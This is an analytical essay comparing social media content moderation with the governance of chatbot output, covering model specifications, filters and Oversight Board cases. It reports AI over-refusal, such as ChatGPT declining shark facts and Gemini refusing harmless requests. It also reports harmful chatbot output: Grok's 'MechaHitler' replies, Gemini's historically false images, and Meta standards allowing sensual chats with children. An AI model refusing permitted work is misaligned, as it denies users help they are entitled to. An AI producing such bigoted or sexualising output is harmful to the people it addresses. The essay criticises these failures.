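# Lessons from social media content moderation for governing what chatbots say

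## How platforms moderate posts and how chatbots are controlled

Content moderation means deciding which content an online service allows, limits or removes, and acting on those decisions. Social media companies have done it for about two decades. Each publishes rules on what its users may post, which most call community standards, and uses paid workers and software to find posts that break them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the output of its services Facebook and Instagram at hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a single quarter.

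Companies that make chatbots now face a related task. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and their rivals run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. The companies have to decide what their chatbots may say, including whether a chatbot will repeat a slur to a historian who asks about it and how cruel a joke it will write for a user who wants one.

Both tasks are hard largely because the same words can mean or do different things in different contexts. Context includes the speaker, target, audience, place, time, purpose and earlier conversation. A friend who says "I know where you live" when turning down an offer of directions is not making a threat. An anonymous account that sends the same sentence to a judge on the night before a verdict is. A novelist may want the line for a villain, and a reporter may quote it from a court file. If someone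 posts it under a politician's photograph, with thousands of angry followers watching, it may encourage them to go to the politician's house.

### The path of a post

Suppose a woman in Dublin photographs a racist slogan on a wall in her street and posts the picture on Facebook with the caption "This is what my neighbours woke up to."

Software checks the post as she uploads it. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which European Union law requires, describes the tools. Rate limits catch accounts that post as fast as a bot. Matching software compares the picture with images, texts and links that Meta has already found to break its rules, and Meta typically removes exact or near-identical copies. Programs called classifiers score new material for how likely it is to break a rule. Meta trains them on the past decisions of human reviewers.

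Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model produces the score, a prediction of whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a person for review. The score above which the system acts is called the threshold. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) says that the software may remove a post by itself when it predicts a violation with near certainty, and that people review less certain cases. The Dublin photograph could be one of those less certain cases, since the picture contains a racist slogan but the caption condemns it.

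Other users can also start the process. A neighbour who scrolls past without reading the caption might report the post. If he reports it as illegal, rather than as a breach of Facebook's rules, a person has to examine the notice; in the first half of 2025, the median time to a first action was 9.2 hours. Meta ranks the review queue by how much harm the content could do, how fast people are sharing it and how likely it is to break a rule. Under the older arrangement, reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, and much of that time on posts that were mild or plainly harmless.

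The reviewer sees the slogan and the caption together and decides whether to remove the post. If the case is too hard or the stakes are too high, she can escalate it to someone with more knowledge or authority. Her decision also becomes a training example for the next version of the classifier. If she removes the post, the woman in Dublin can appeal and get a second review. If that appeal fails, she may be able to go to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to rule on its moderation decisions.

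How much of this work software does by itself varies widely from rule to rule. The figures below, from Meta's report, cover Facebook in the European Union from January to June 2025. The percentages are calculated from the report's counts.

| Rule | Posts removed | Removed by automation | Appeals that ended in restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
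| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All rules | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

Software handles spam almost alone. People still handle most bullying and incitement, where the decision depends heavily on who is speaking to whom. The last column is easy to misread, because a restoration can result from an appeal made in an earlier period, and people appeal only the removals they think they can overturn. Still, more than half of the appeals over nudity succeeded, though software handles that category nearly by itself, so heavy automation evidently does not ensure that contested cases are decided correctly.

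Other platforms rely on software at least as much. TikTok acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reported. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed through the companies' own channels since the Digital Services Act began to apply. Meta has since begun giving more of the work to newer AI systems. It promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people would still write the policies and make the highest-stakes decisions, and that users could still report posts and appeal.

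A post that survives this process can stay up, but the platform may still choose not to promote it. A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, writing in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, describes a platform as a stack of layers: the posts themselves, the ranking that orders them, the recommendations that show them to strangers, and the advertising. The standard gets stricter as the company does more to spread a post. So Facebook might leave the Dublin photograph up for the woman's friends but not recommend it to anyone else.

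### Two ways of getting it wrong

A false positive is acceptable content that a moderator or a program treats as a violation. A false negative is a violation that gets through. Meta's 2022 explanation illustrates both with three images. The first is a post with a misleading headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of that post, identical except for a computer's menu bar along the top. In the third, someone has changed two words to make the headline true. A person can see in seconds that only the third is acceptable. Matching software that is too strict about what counts as a copy will miss the screenshot, which is a false negative. If the software is too loose, it will catch the screenshot but also delete the corrected headline, which is a false positive.

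Platforms learn about many of their mistakes from complaints. In the six months the table covers, Facebook restored about 786,000 posts in the EU after their authors appealed. People who had reported posts that Facebook left up asked for another review 1.9 million times, and Facebook removed the content in about 190,000 of those cases. Meta also publishes an overturn rate for automated decisions, 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram, but warns that some restorations do not correct an error and some errors never lead to a restoration.

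Meta also says that it removed less than 0.1% of all content by mistake. This is a share of everything people posted, nearly all of which nobody considered removing, so it does not show what share of removals were wrong. Even such a small share can be a large number of posts. For example, 0.1% of 100 billion posts would be 100 million.

Chatbots and other generative systems make the same two kinds of error. A false positive is an over-refusal, in which the system declines a request it should have answered. For example, the image generator Midjourney banned a list of words about the human reproductive system to stop people from making sexual pictures, so a user who typed "cervix" got no image (Gahntz, 2023, *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*). The ban would also have blocked a medical illustrator. A false negative would be a chatbot giving working instructions for a bomb.

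### The path of a chatbot request

Now suppose the woman in Dublin types the full slogan into a chatbot and asks what it means and where it comes from.

Much of how a chatbot responds is settled months earlier, in training. Developers can filter the text from which the model first learns. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the tendencies behind the ones that score well. The scores often derive from the judgments of annotators, people whom the company pays or asks to label or compare answers. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), a long paper mostly from Google DeepMind, suggests that annotators may be asked to apply the company's rubric regardless of their own opinions.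 In those cases, the model's manners reflect the company's decision about its product rather than the public's taste.

Many developers write such decisions down in a model specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave, though companies use various names for it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company describes as one part of a wider safety strategy, distinguishes root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks conflicting instructions by source, with the platform first, then the developer, then the user. In examples from OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a hard safety rule outranks a user's request for help with making a bomb, but a request to be roasted outranks a lower-level default against abuse, so the model should generally comply. People still disagree about whether such documents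 should rely mainly on rules or leave more to judgement.

The woman may be using a chatbot that belongs to an operator, a business that builds a product on another company's model. Many chatbots work this way. The operator gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. One operator could build a homework helper for ten-year-olds and another a research tool for historians on the same model, and they would have good reason to treat her slogan differently. Operators can also add their own precautions, as Snapchat did after launching its My AI chatbot.

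If the company uses an input filter, her message goes through it next. The filter is typically another classifier, which scores the request before the model answers. Forum AI's writer calls it the closest descendant of the old keep-or-remove decision. It suits narrow products such as a restaurant chain's support bot, which has no need to write screenplays. It works badly for general products, because a filter that reacts only to the slogan will stop both the woman and the vandal. The writer would rather use this stage to gather information about what the user wants and why, and pass it on to the model.

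If the request gets through, the model might explain the slogan and its history, explain it without repeating the slur, give a vague paragraph about hateful language, or decline. An output filter may check the text. According to Forum AI's writer, this check usually runs while the answer is already appearing on the user's screen, on the assumption that most answers are fine. If the company decides that a user is breaking its usage policy, it can suspend the account, much as a platform would.

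### What changes when the company's system writes the text

Ruth Appel's workshop paper, *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024), compares 21 features of social media and generative AI. A peer-reviewed version of the comparison appears in *Position* (Appel, 2025). Appel focuses on affordances, meaning what each technology allows people to do, and uses the comparison to support recommendations to policymakers.

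Social media and chatbots raise many of the same concerns, including political bias, young people's wellbeing and the integrity of elections. Accusations of bias against chatbots came early. In 2023, as Gahntz notes, ChatGPT would write a positive poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump, and conservatives reacted much as they had to takedowns on Twitter and Facebook.

Appel's comparison also identifies differences in business model, legal liability, and the timing and visibility of moderation. A generative AI company mostly exercises its control before delivering a response, where users cannot see it. The list does not rank these differences, but some matter far more than others for moderation.

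The deepest difference between platforms and chatbots is probably authorship. The woman in Dublin wrote the caption that Facebook carried, whereas a chatbot's explanation of the slogan comes from the company's own product. Leibo and colleagues expect this to make chatbot companies stricter than platforms, because people may take a chatbot's words as the company's own, and the resulting standards may look like the guidance a corporation gives employees who represent it in public. The law also gives chatbot companies reason to be stricter. Platforms have had a contested but fairly settled liability regime for years, while courts are still working out who is liable for what a chatbot says. Forum AI's writer cites Air Canada, which lost before a civil tribunal after arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and the suit against Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old who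 died by suicide after an intense relationship with one of its chatbots. A federal judge did not accept Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The parties settled in early 2026, which left the larger question open.

Authorship also gives a chatbot company more options than a platform has. A platform can remove a user's post, show it to fewer people or label it, but it does not get to rewrite it. A chatbot company can try to make its chatbot give a better answer. Forum AI's writer considers this a great improvement because the debate can move from what to take down to what a good answer would contain. That seems right, but shaping answers is also a much greater power than deleting posts, and it is harder to observe.

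When a platform removes a post, its author notices, her friends may have seen it, and a regulator can require the company to count it. The table above comes from such counts. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user at least sees the refusal. But if training has made a model avoid part of a subject, the user gets a fluent answer with something missing and has no reason to suspect it. Nobody can count these omissions from a log of removals. People found the discrepancy between the two poems by making matching requests and comparing the results, and outsiders who want to study what a chatbot says and omits have to do something similar on a larger scale.

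Privacy also matters, because most posts have an audience and platforms came to rely on what that audience did. Early classifiers analysed words and images, which people evaded by misspelling slurs, hiding text inside pictures and changing their code words from week to week. So moderation teams turned to behaviour. According to Forum AI, a misinformation classifier might barely examine what a post said and look mainly at how fast, and in what pattern, accounts were resharing it. This worked better, and it was easier to defend in public because the company could say it was acting on conduct, not opinion.

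A conversation between one person and a chatbot produces no resharing. OpenAI and Anthropic have used account-level signals to detect coordinated activity across users, but most of the network signals that platforms rely on have no counterpart in chat, so chatbot companies have to go back to judging the words. They also lose a way to prioritize content for review. Meta's review queue puts fast-spreading posts near the top, but a private answer does not spread unless the user copies it somewhere else. A stranger on Facebook can report a threat, whereas the only witness to a harmful chatbot answer may be the person who wanted it, so harmful content that moderation misses is likely to go unreported much more often than on a public feed.

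### The chatbot as its own moderator

Leibo and colleagues argue instead that a chatbot does face a content moderation problem, that of moderating its own content. They add that people face the same problem. Anyone with ordinary social skills regulates what they say all day, and does so differently with friends, with family and at work. The paper treats a forum moderator's sense of what suits the forum as another case of the same ability.

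They call the standard appropriateness. It guides conduct, dress and speech by requiring some things and ruling out others, and it varies with situation, identity, role and culture. Talking loudly is fine in a park but rude in a cinema. A man may make a sharp joke about his own father and still take offence when a friend agrees too warmly. "Men should protect women" is chivalrous in one culture and sexist in another, though a writing assistant for fantasy games might properly give the line to a medieval knight in either. People mostly adjust to these differences automatically, and they follow many norms that nobody could state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

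On this view, no single standard can be right for every use of a model. In the paper's example, two phone apps, Tech Support and Comedy Writing Assistant, run on the same underlying model and have the same abilities, but the user's choice of app changes what the model may appropriately say. Someone who opens the comedy app for help with a printer and gets a joke has no real grounds for complaint. Leibo and colleagues are equally concerned about chatbots that refuse too often. They attribute much of the blandness of chatbots to missing context, which makes it safer to talk like a corporate helpline. The user knows who she is, why she is asking and who made the product, but the chatbot has only its prompt and cannot tell whether one person or a crowd is reading.

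The paper is theoretical and contains no test of whether a chatbot built along these lines would make fewer mistakes. Its comparison with a socially skilled person fits training well, since training gives the model general habits of speech rather than a list of banned posts. The comparison fits filters much less well. An input or output filter is a separate program that scores text it did not write and blocks whatever exceeds a threshold. Platform classifiers work the same way, so filters should be expected to fail in the same ways. Another difference is that people learn what is appropriate from the reactions of those around them, whereas a chatbot's habits come largely from annotators who apply a company's rubric outside the conversation where the answer will appear.

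A chatbot company is partly like a platform and partly like a speaker, but almost all the experience of moderating social media comes from platforms. Some of that experience concerns language and scale, and seems to apply wherever a company must judge huge numbers of sentences by a written rule. Some of it depended on public posts, bystanders who complained, and networks of accounts that revealed coordinated abuse. It is unclear which lessons apply to a private conversation in which a machine writes one side.

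## Writing rules that people and machines can apply

Facebook's moderators once worked from a single page of rules. They had to delete nudity, pictures of Hitler and other listed content, along with anything else that made them uncomfortable. Dave Willner, who joined the content team in 2008 and looked at about 15,000 photos a day, soon found these rules inadequate, as Angwin and Grassegger reported in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (2017).

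Lawyers distinguish between standards and rules. A standard states an aim and leaves people to work out what it requires, as when a restaurant asks its guests to dress respectably. A rule names something anyone can check, such as a jacket and tie. People can adapt a standard to an unusual case, but two people may apply the same standard differently. Rules are quicker to apply and easier to check, but they give the wrong result whenever the thing they name doesn't match the aim, as when the restaurant admits a guest in a filthy jacket and tie.

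### Why platforms wrote so much down

Facebook's first reviewers were mostly young American graduates working in California, and most users were American students, so the two groups tended to be uncomfortable with the same things. That changed when the company hired reviewers abroad. In a talk that Iyer published as *Transcript* (2024), Willner recalled Facebook's first attempt to outsource nudity moderation to India. The rules listed specific things to remove and added a catch-all for anything else sexually explicit. The new moderators immediately began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands.

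Reviewers with similar backgrounds disagreed too. Facebook asked 12 full-time employees, who had spent a year reporting child sexual abuse images to the American clearinghouse for such material, to decide separately which images in a set they would report. In Willner's recollection, they agreed about 40% of the time. Each reviewer may have been more consistent than that figure suggests. If he meant that all 12 gave the same answer, and their mistakes were independent, each could have given the usual answer about 93% of the time. But even then, one decision in 14 would have depended on who reviewed the image, in the category where Willner thought people would expect agreement to come most easily.

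He and his colleagues therefore tried to replace value judgements with descriptions of things a reviewer could see. His boss, Jud Hoffman, helped turn "credible threat" into a checklist of time, place, method and target. If a post specified any three of these, reviewers removed it.

Two reviewers can easily agree on how to apply that test, but it misses much of what makes a threat frightening. "I know where you live", sent anonymously to a judge the night before a verdict, stays up because it gives only a target and perhaps a place. "I'm going to hit Dave with a pillow at the office party on Friday" is harmless, but it would be removed because it gives all four details (target, method, place and time).

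Every mistake of this kind is a reason to add an exception. YouTube's moderators had a six-page booklet by the autumn of 2006, and Type Investigations (2016) describes staff scribbling on their copies and adding new bullet points every few weeks. Willner's rulebook for Facebook had reached 15,000 words when he left in 2013. According to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, Facebook's guidelines eventually filled hundreds of pages, and thousands of mostly outsourced moderators had to enforce them.

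Public blame also makes rulebooks longer. Slate Star Codex's *In Mod We Trust* (2019) imagines the coverage if Facebook had no written exceptions for breasts and blamed a bad removal on one moderator. Reporters would mock the excuse and demand procedures. A company that follows a written rule, even a bad one, can at least point to it when criticized. The blogger had worked for four years in a psychiatric hospital and thought every oppressive rule there went back to a lawsuit or an investigative report. The argument rests on experience rather than a study, but it would explain why rulebooks tend to grow even when nobody likes the result.

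People cannot use a very long rulebook. Willner puts the practical limit at five or six pages for someone making a thousand decisions a day. Reviewers read the rules, form a rough idea of them, and apply that idea until a supervisor corrects them. New exceptions also reach reviewers slowly. After the actor Burt Reynolds died, Facebook decided to allow a newsworthy nude photograph of him. BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* found that outsourced moderators did not hear about the exception until four days later, after they had spent hours deleting tributes.

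Not every platform took this route. In *Content or Context Moderation?* (Caplan, 2018), Robyn Caplan of the research institute Data & Society used interviews with 10 platforms to distinguish three ways of organising moderation. At artisanal companies, such as Vimeo, Medium and Patreon, a small staff reviews posts by hand, and the people who write the policy tend to work alongside the people who enforce it. Reddit and Wikimedia are community-reliant, which means that volunteers enforce a small central team's policies and usually set norms for their own parts of the site. Facebook and Google are industrial companies, which use automation heavily, turn policies into operating instructions and keep the writers apart from the enforcers. TSPA's *Policy Models*, a guide for people in the trade, points out that the types can overlap, since a company can have both volunteers and a large paid workforce.

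Caplan finds that each arrangement trades attention to context against consistency. On an artisanal team, a reviewer unsure about the photograph of the racist slogan in Dublin could ask the person who wrote the hate speech policy what the policy was for. An industrial reviewer would have only the text of the policy and perhaps a few seconds to decide.

### White men and black children

The best-known example of what this can produce is a slide from Facebook's internal training documents, which Angwin and Grassegger obtained for ProPublica. Reviewers had to pick which of three groups Facebook protected from hate speech, and the correct answer was white men, not female drivers or black children.

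Facebook reached that answer in steps, beginning with a list of protected traits: race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation and serious disability or disease. Reviewers were to delete slurs, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack on groups defined by one of these traits. The list protected every race and both sexes equally, so reviewers did not have to decide which groups were vulnerable in which countries. Reviewers in Dublin and Hyderabad could easily have disagreed about that.

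Facebook also had to decide how to treat groups defined by two traits. A group was protected if both traits were, but if one was not, the group became a "subset" and users could say much more about it. A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that some of these groups, such as female drivers, had not seemed especially sensitive, and Facebook's default was to allow speech. That default has some appeal, because few people would want a global company to delete every joke about female drivers.

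| Group | First trait | Second trait | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race (listed) | Sex (listed) | Yes |
| Female drivers | Sex (listed) | Driving (not listed) | No |
| Black children | Race (listed) | Age (not listed) | No |
| Radicalized Muslims | Religion (listed) | Being radicalized (not listed) | No |

Reviewers who followed these steps would reach the same answer every time, but the answer for black children would be indefensible. A user could get around the rule against attacking black people by attacking black children instead, even though that is at least as racist and targets people less able to defend themselves.

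Facebook's decisions on real posts followed the same pattern. Clay Higgins, a US congressman, wrote "Kill them all" about "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left the post up because he had named a subset of Muslims. Didi Delgado, a Boston poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people are racist, and Facebook deleted her post and disabled her account for a week.

Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected to the first step because she thought that treating all races alike would protect "the people who least need it". Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, replied that a worldwide community disagrees about what is acceptable and that no policy for it would always give perfect outcomes. Whoever is right, the absurd answer about black children comes from the second step, which made protection depend on how a user described the target rather than on what the attack was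 about. Facebook could have protected any subset that a user attacked because of its protected trait. Reviewers would then have had to judge what each insult was about, which is the kind of judgement the rules existed to avoid, and a joke about women's parking might still have been hard to classify.

Facebook patched its rules with exceptions. When large numbers of Syrians began arriving in Europe, it gave migrants a "quasi-protected" status, so users could call them filthy but not filth. It also banned users from saying that anyone belonged in a concentration camp, but made an exception for Nazis. Each patch makes sense as a response to a particular post, but no user could guess the full set of rules. In 2017, Facebook did not publish these rules and usually did not tell users which one they had broken.

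### What chatbot makers have written

One model gives all of a chatbot's answers, so the company does not need thousands of people to agree when it answers. But the annotators whose ratings shape the model still need to agree, and the model can misapply a vague instruction, much as a new employee can. Willner, who later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT at its launch would not give facts about sharks because the company had taught it that violence was bad. The moderators who removed photographs of kissing made a similar mistake, because they too were following a broad instruction without sharing its writer's sense of what it covered.

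OpenAI has responded with a long set of written rules, the Model Spec. In the version dated 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), root rules, which nobody can override, mostly prohibit things, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Context can implicitly override some defaults, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly agreed to some swearing. Users can change other defaults, such as those on truthfulness, only by asking explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these defaults should not "quietly drift based on vibes".

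For grey areas, OpenAI adds lists of considerations to weigh and pairs of good and bad answers. In one pair, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the good answer supplies it, while the bad one makes the user work through ethical questions first.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic generally favours cultivating "good values and judgment" over strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does impose. It keeps a short list of hard constraints that the model should not break whatever the argument, such as those on mass-casualty weapons and sexual material involving children. A historian's question about a slur falls outside that list, so the answer depends on the model's judgement.

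Anthropic has a reason for using rules sparingly that has no close parallel in platform moderation. Suppose a company trains a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when the advice is useless to the person. Anthropic worries that the model will learn a broader lesson, that it is the sort of assistant that protects itself before it helps anyone. A human reviewer can apply a silly rule about migrants and filth while still thinking it silly, but training a model on a silly rule may change how it behaves elsewhere. The shark refusals suggest that such spillover is a real problem.

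The two companies have since moved closer together. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five broad values, including honesty, limiting harm and staying true to what people intend, according to a company notice reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI also clarified how the model should exercise judgement in unfamiliar situations and removed most of its detailed guidance on style. In August, it had already dropped guidance written for models that could not yet reason at length, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Platform rulebooks mostly grew, whereas OpenAI can remove instructions its models no longer need, although it has also kept adding sections, including one for users under 18 in December 2025.

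OpenAI and Anthropic still differ in emphasis. OpenAI wants the model to follow a chain of command even where some people would dislike the result. It argues that a model that obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society would make OpenAI the judge of everyone's morals. Anthropic relies more on the model's own values. It is hard to tell from the documents how much this changes ordinary answers, because both companies use fixed prohibitions for the gravest harms and leave room for context in much of the rest.

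### Three failures

In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 received images that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where doing so was plainly wrong. It also said the model had become more cautious than intended and was refusing harmless requests.

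The aim was reasonable, since someone who asks for a picture of a doctor should not always get a white man. As with Facebook's subsets, the trouble began when the system applied a sensible instruction to a case its writers had not considered. Willner, judging from outside, thought the cause was almost certainly a poorly considered choice, either in the training instructions or in a step that altered users' requests before they reached the model.

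In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages. Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved them, yet they allowed a chatbot to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation and to write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples about children erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

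The standards included sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable replies, as Willner would have wanted for a human workforce, so vagueness was not the problem. Detailed drafting helps people apply a rule consistently, but it doesn't make the rule right. It may even make a bad rule harder to notice, since people who spend months separating one forbidden phrase from another can stop asking whether a chatbot should be having the conversation at all.

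In July 2025, after a change of a few sentences to its instructions, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on the social network X, where Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot. Days earlier, xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The company later blamed an update that was live for about 16 hours. The update told Grok not to fear offending people and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it answered bigoted posts with bigoted replies.

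This failure counts against relying on loosely worded instructions, though it was a poor test of judgement because the instructions pushed the model towards the tone of whoever was talking to it. It also shows how quickly a bad instruction can take effect. Facebook needed four days to tell its contractors about one photograph. A chatbot company can change every answer within minutes, so it can fix mistakes quickly, but no slow or stubborn employee will keep applying the old rule until it does. The obvious precaution is to test even a short change on a large set of difficult prompts before releasing it.

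### Is "what is permitted?" the wrong question?

The former Meta safety worker who writes for Forum AI thinks rules were always the wrong way to frame the problem. The writer considers model specifications a necessary start but thinks they repeat the weakness of the takedown regime, because they are about whether an output is permitted, when they should be about what it will do and whom it will affect. The writer's colleague Robbie Goldfarb instead proposes a "window of reason", in which an answer is good enough if qualified experts in the subject would consider it reasonable in the context. Forum AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells chatbot evaluations based on standards its experts help define.

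Meta's standards are good evidence for the complaint. Reuters reported a caution in the document that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. The standards set the limit of what the company would tolerate. A child psychologist asked what a chatbot should say to a flirtatious 13-year-old would not have started from that limit. In less alarming cases, too, an answer can follow every rule and still be poor. For example, a chatbot could give the woman in Dublin two vague paragraphs about hateful language without telling her anything about the slogan on her wall.

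But people use rules to know what to expect, as well as to find the best answer to one question. OpenAI argues that a public text lets users tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or intended, and that the model seldom has enough information about a user's situation to work everything out from scratch. A novelist who knows that a chatbot will write a villain's threats can plan a book around it. If the chatbot instead estimates the consequences anew each time, it may help her with chapter three and then refuse to help with chapter nine.

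Equal treatment is a stronger reason for written rules. A panel that saw ChatGPT's responses to the Biden and Trump poem requests separately might have found each one reasonable. The fault was the difference between them, which directly breaks a rule that the model should treat such requests alike. Written rules also expose favouritism by the people in charge. Facebook's documents indicated that Trump's posts proposing to ban Muslim immigration broke its written policy against calls for exclusion, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Mark Zuckerberg had ordered an exemption.

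Finally, outsiders and the company's own staff can test a model against a rule. Along with its 2026 explanation, OpenAI released test scenarios meant to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible. Someone could test for reasonableness too, but they would first have to choose the experts and tell them what to look for. Willner's 12 colleagues had a year's practice on a single narrow question and still disagreed. Goldfarb's window allows for some disagreement, because a chatbot's answer only has to fall within the range that experts accept. But when Forum AI turns the experts' views into a rubric that raters can apply to thousands of answers, it is writing rules. They may be better rules, with more attention to consequences, but Forum AI will face the same problems with exceptions and odd cases that Willner did.

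People would still have to make these decisions if models were more intelligent. OpenAI argues that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" where people's values conflict, and that an instruction only to be helpful and safe would give the public nothing specific to debate. This is a convincing argument for writing the decisions down, but a weaker one for any particular level of detail. OpenAI's own recent cuts to its rules suggest that it had written more than it needed.

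For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran design workshops with 33 moderation professionals from technology companies and civil society, who agreed that good moderation is both consistent and contextual. Chatbot developers could sensibly reserve fixed rules for cases where a single error could be catastrophic or where people need to compare how the system treats different users. Most requests for jokes, fiction and explanations fall into neither group. For these, a stated aim and a few well-chosen examples will probably work better than a long list of rules, so long as someone regularly checks how the model applies them.

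### Are chatbot policies too thin?

In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of the Oversight Board, called the content policies of language models "paper-thin". They noted that Meta's public community standards run to roughly 80 pages, while its use policy for Meta AI is just over three pages and OpenAI's guidelines are just over 1,000 words. They warned that short bans on "impersonation" or "disinformation" would raise the same problems of interpretation that platforms had already faced.

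The warning is sound, but the measurement of OpenAI is misleading. The Model Spec in force in December 2025, when the warning was written, ran to about 40,000 words. A figure of 1,000 words fits a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the product. The Model Spec sets out how the model should behave, so it is closer to a platform's content rules. Anthropic's constitution, published the following month, is also long. The complaint about length was therefore wrong for OpenAI and soon out of date for Anthropic. However, much of both documents covers other matters, such as whose instructions the model should follow, and neither is an 80-page account of nudity, bullying and scams.

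Meta's case is worse because it had more than 200 pages of detailed standards, while the public had only three pages. Carozza and Nossel were right that outsiders could learn very little from the published policy, but Meta had already drawn the lines they asked for in private, and some were appalling. Reuters got Meta to remove the passages about children by asking about them, which any parent could have done earlier if Meta had published the standards.

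## Judging what words mean in context, and whose judgement counts

Meta's rules allow a slur when users mock, condemn or discuss it, report someone else's use of it, or apply it to themselves, as long as they make their purpose clear. Few people would object to these exceptions, but a reviewer can't tell from the word alone whether one applies. The evidence may be in the caption or the picture, or it may be common knowledge in the user's country but unknown to the reviewer.

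### Four decisions that Meta got wrong

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a photograph of a wampum belt on Facebook. Makers weave these belts from shells to record stories and agreements, and this one was about the unmarked graves that a First Nation had discovered at a former residential school in Kamloops, British Columbia. The artist called it "Kill the Indian / Save the Man", quoting the army officer who set up the first federal boarding school for Indigenous children in the United States.

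The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* describes how Meta then handled the post. One classifier flagged it without much confidence. Another predicted that many people would see it, so Meta's system sent it to a human reviewer, who removed it as hate speech. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer made the same mistake. Both seem to have judged the post by the phrase "Kill the Indian". They missed the quotation marks, the description of the belt and the artist's statement that the "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story". The post was counter-speech, which opposes hatred and often has to quote it. Meta said that a reviewer did not need to know the history to get the case right. That is true, but it makes the error more worrying, because the post contained everything the reviewers needed.

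Both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region, far from North America, but reviewers with local knowledge made a similar mistake three months later. An Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted a series of pictures, each showing an Arabic word used against effeminate men, such as "zamel". The caption, in Arabic and English, explained that the user did not condone the insults and wanted to reclaim them, which means taking over a hostile word and using it with pride. According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), five reviewers, all fluent in Arabic, looked at the post in turn as reports and appeals came in. One left it up, one removed it, one restored it, one removed it again and one upheld the removal.

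The three reviewers who got it wrong apparently judged the words in the pictures without giving enough weight to the caption. Meta could not explain their decisions because its reviewers do not record their reasons. Meta gave the reviewers their instructions in English, and the Board recommended translating these into the Arabic dialects they spoke. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form. An employee is more likely to notice the removal of an English post from an account with many American followers.

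In the third case, the reviewer followed Meta's instructions. In July 2022, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, with his beard forming a fist around a chained woman. The caption included "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei" but which Iranian protesters had chanted for years to mean "down with Khamenei". The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) explains that Meta generally allowed "death to" statements, but required reviewers to remove them, whatever the context, when they targeted people in certain high-risk categories, including heads of state. The post was therefore removed because of the slogan's literal meaning, although Meta would have allowed the user to write "down with Khamenei".

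No single rule can cover every use of "marg bar" ("death to"). The Board pointed out that "marg bar Salman Rushdie" is very different from the protesters' slogan, because a fatwa calls for Rushdie's death and people have tried to kill him. Meta replied that it needs clear-cut rules at its scale and that telling rhetoric from a credible threat is hard. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because reviewers did not need to work out what each poster intended. Meta could have found out once how Iranian protesters use the slogan and told every reviewer. It had done something similar during three earlier periods of protest and elections. After Meta agreed to do so again, the Board counted about 30% more Instagram posts containing the slogan, according to Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests*, but found no significant change on Facebook.

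A mistranslation caused a much larger failure with the Arabic word "shaheed". Meta treated the word as praise whenever anyone used it for a person on the company's list of dangerous individuals, because the usual English translation, "martyr", is a compliment. But speakers of Arabic and other languages also use "shaheed" for soldiers, disaster victims and people who die in accidents, and some families use it as a name. Meta did not apply its usual exception for news reporting, so it could remove a journalist's article for using the word neutrally about a dead militant. Meta estimates that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, according to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*.

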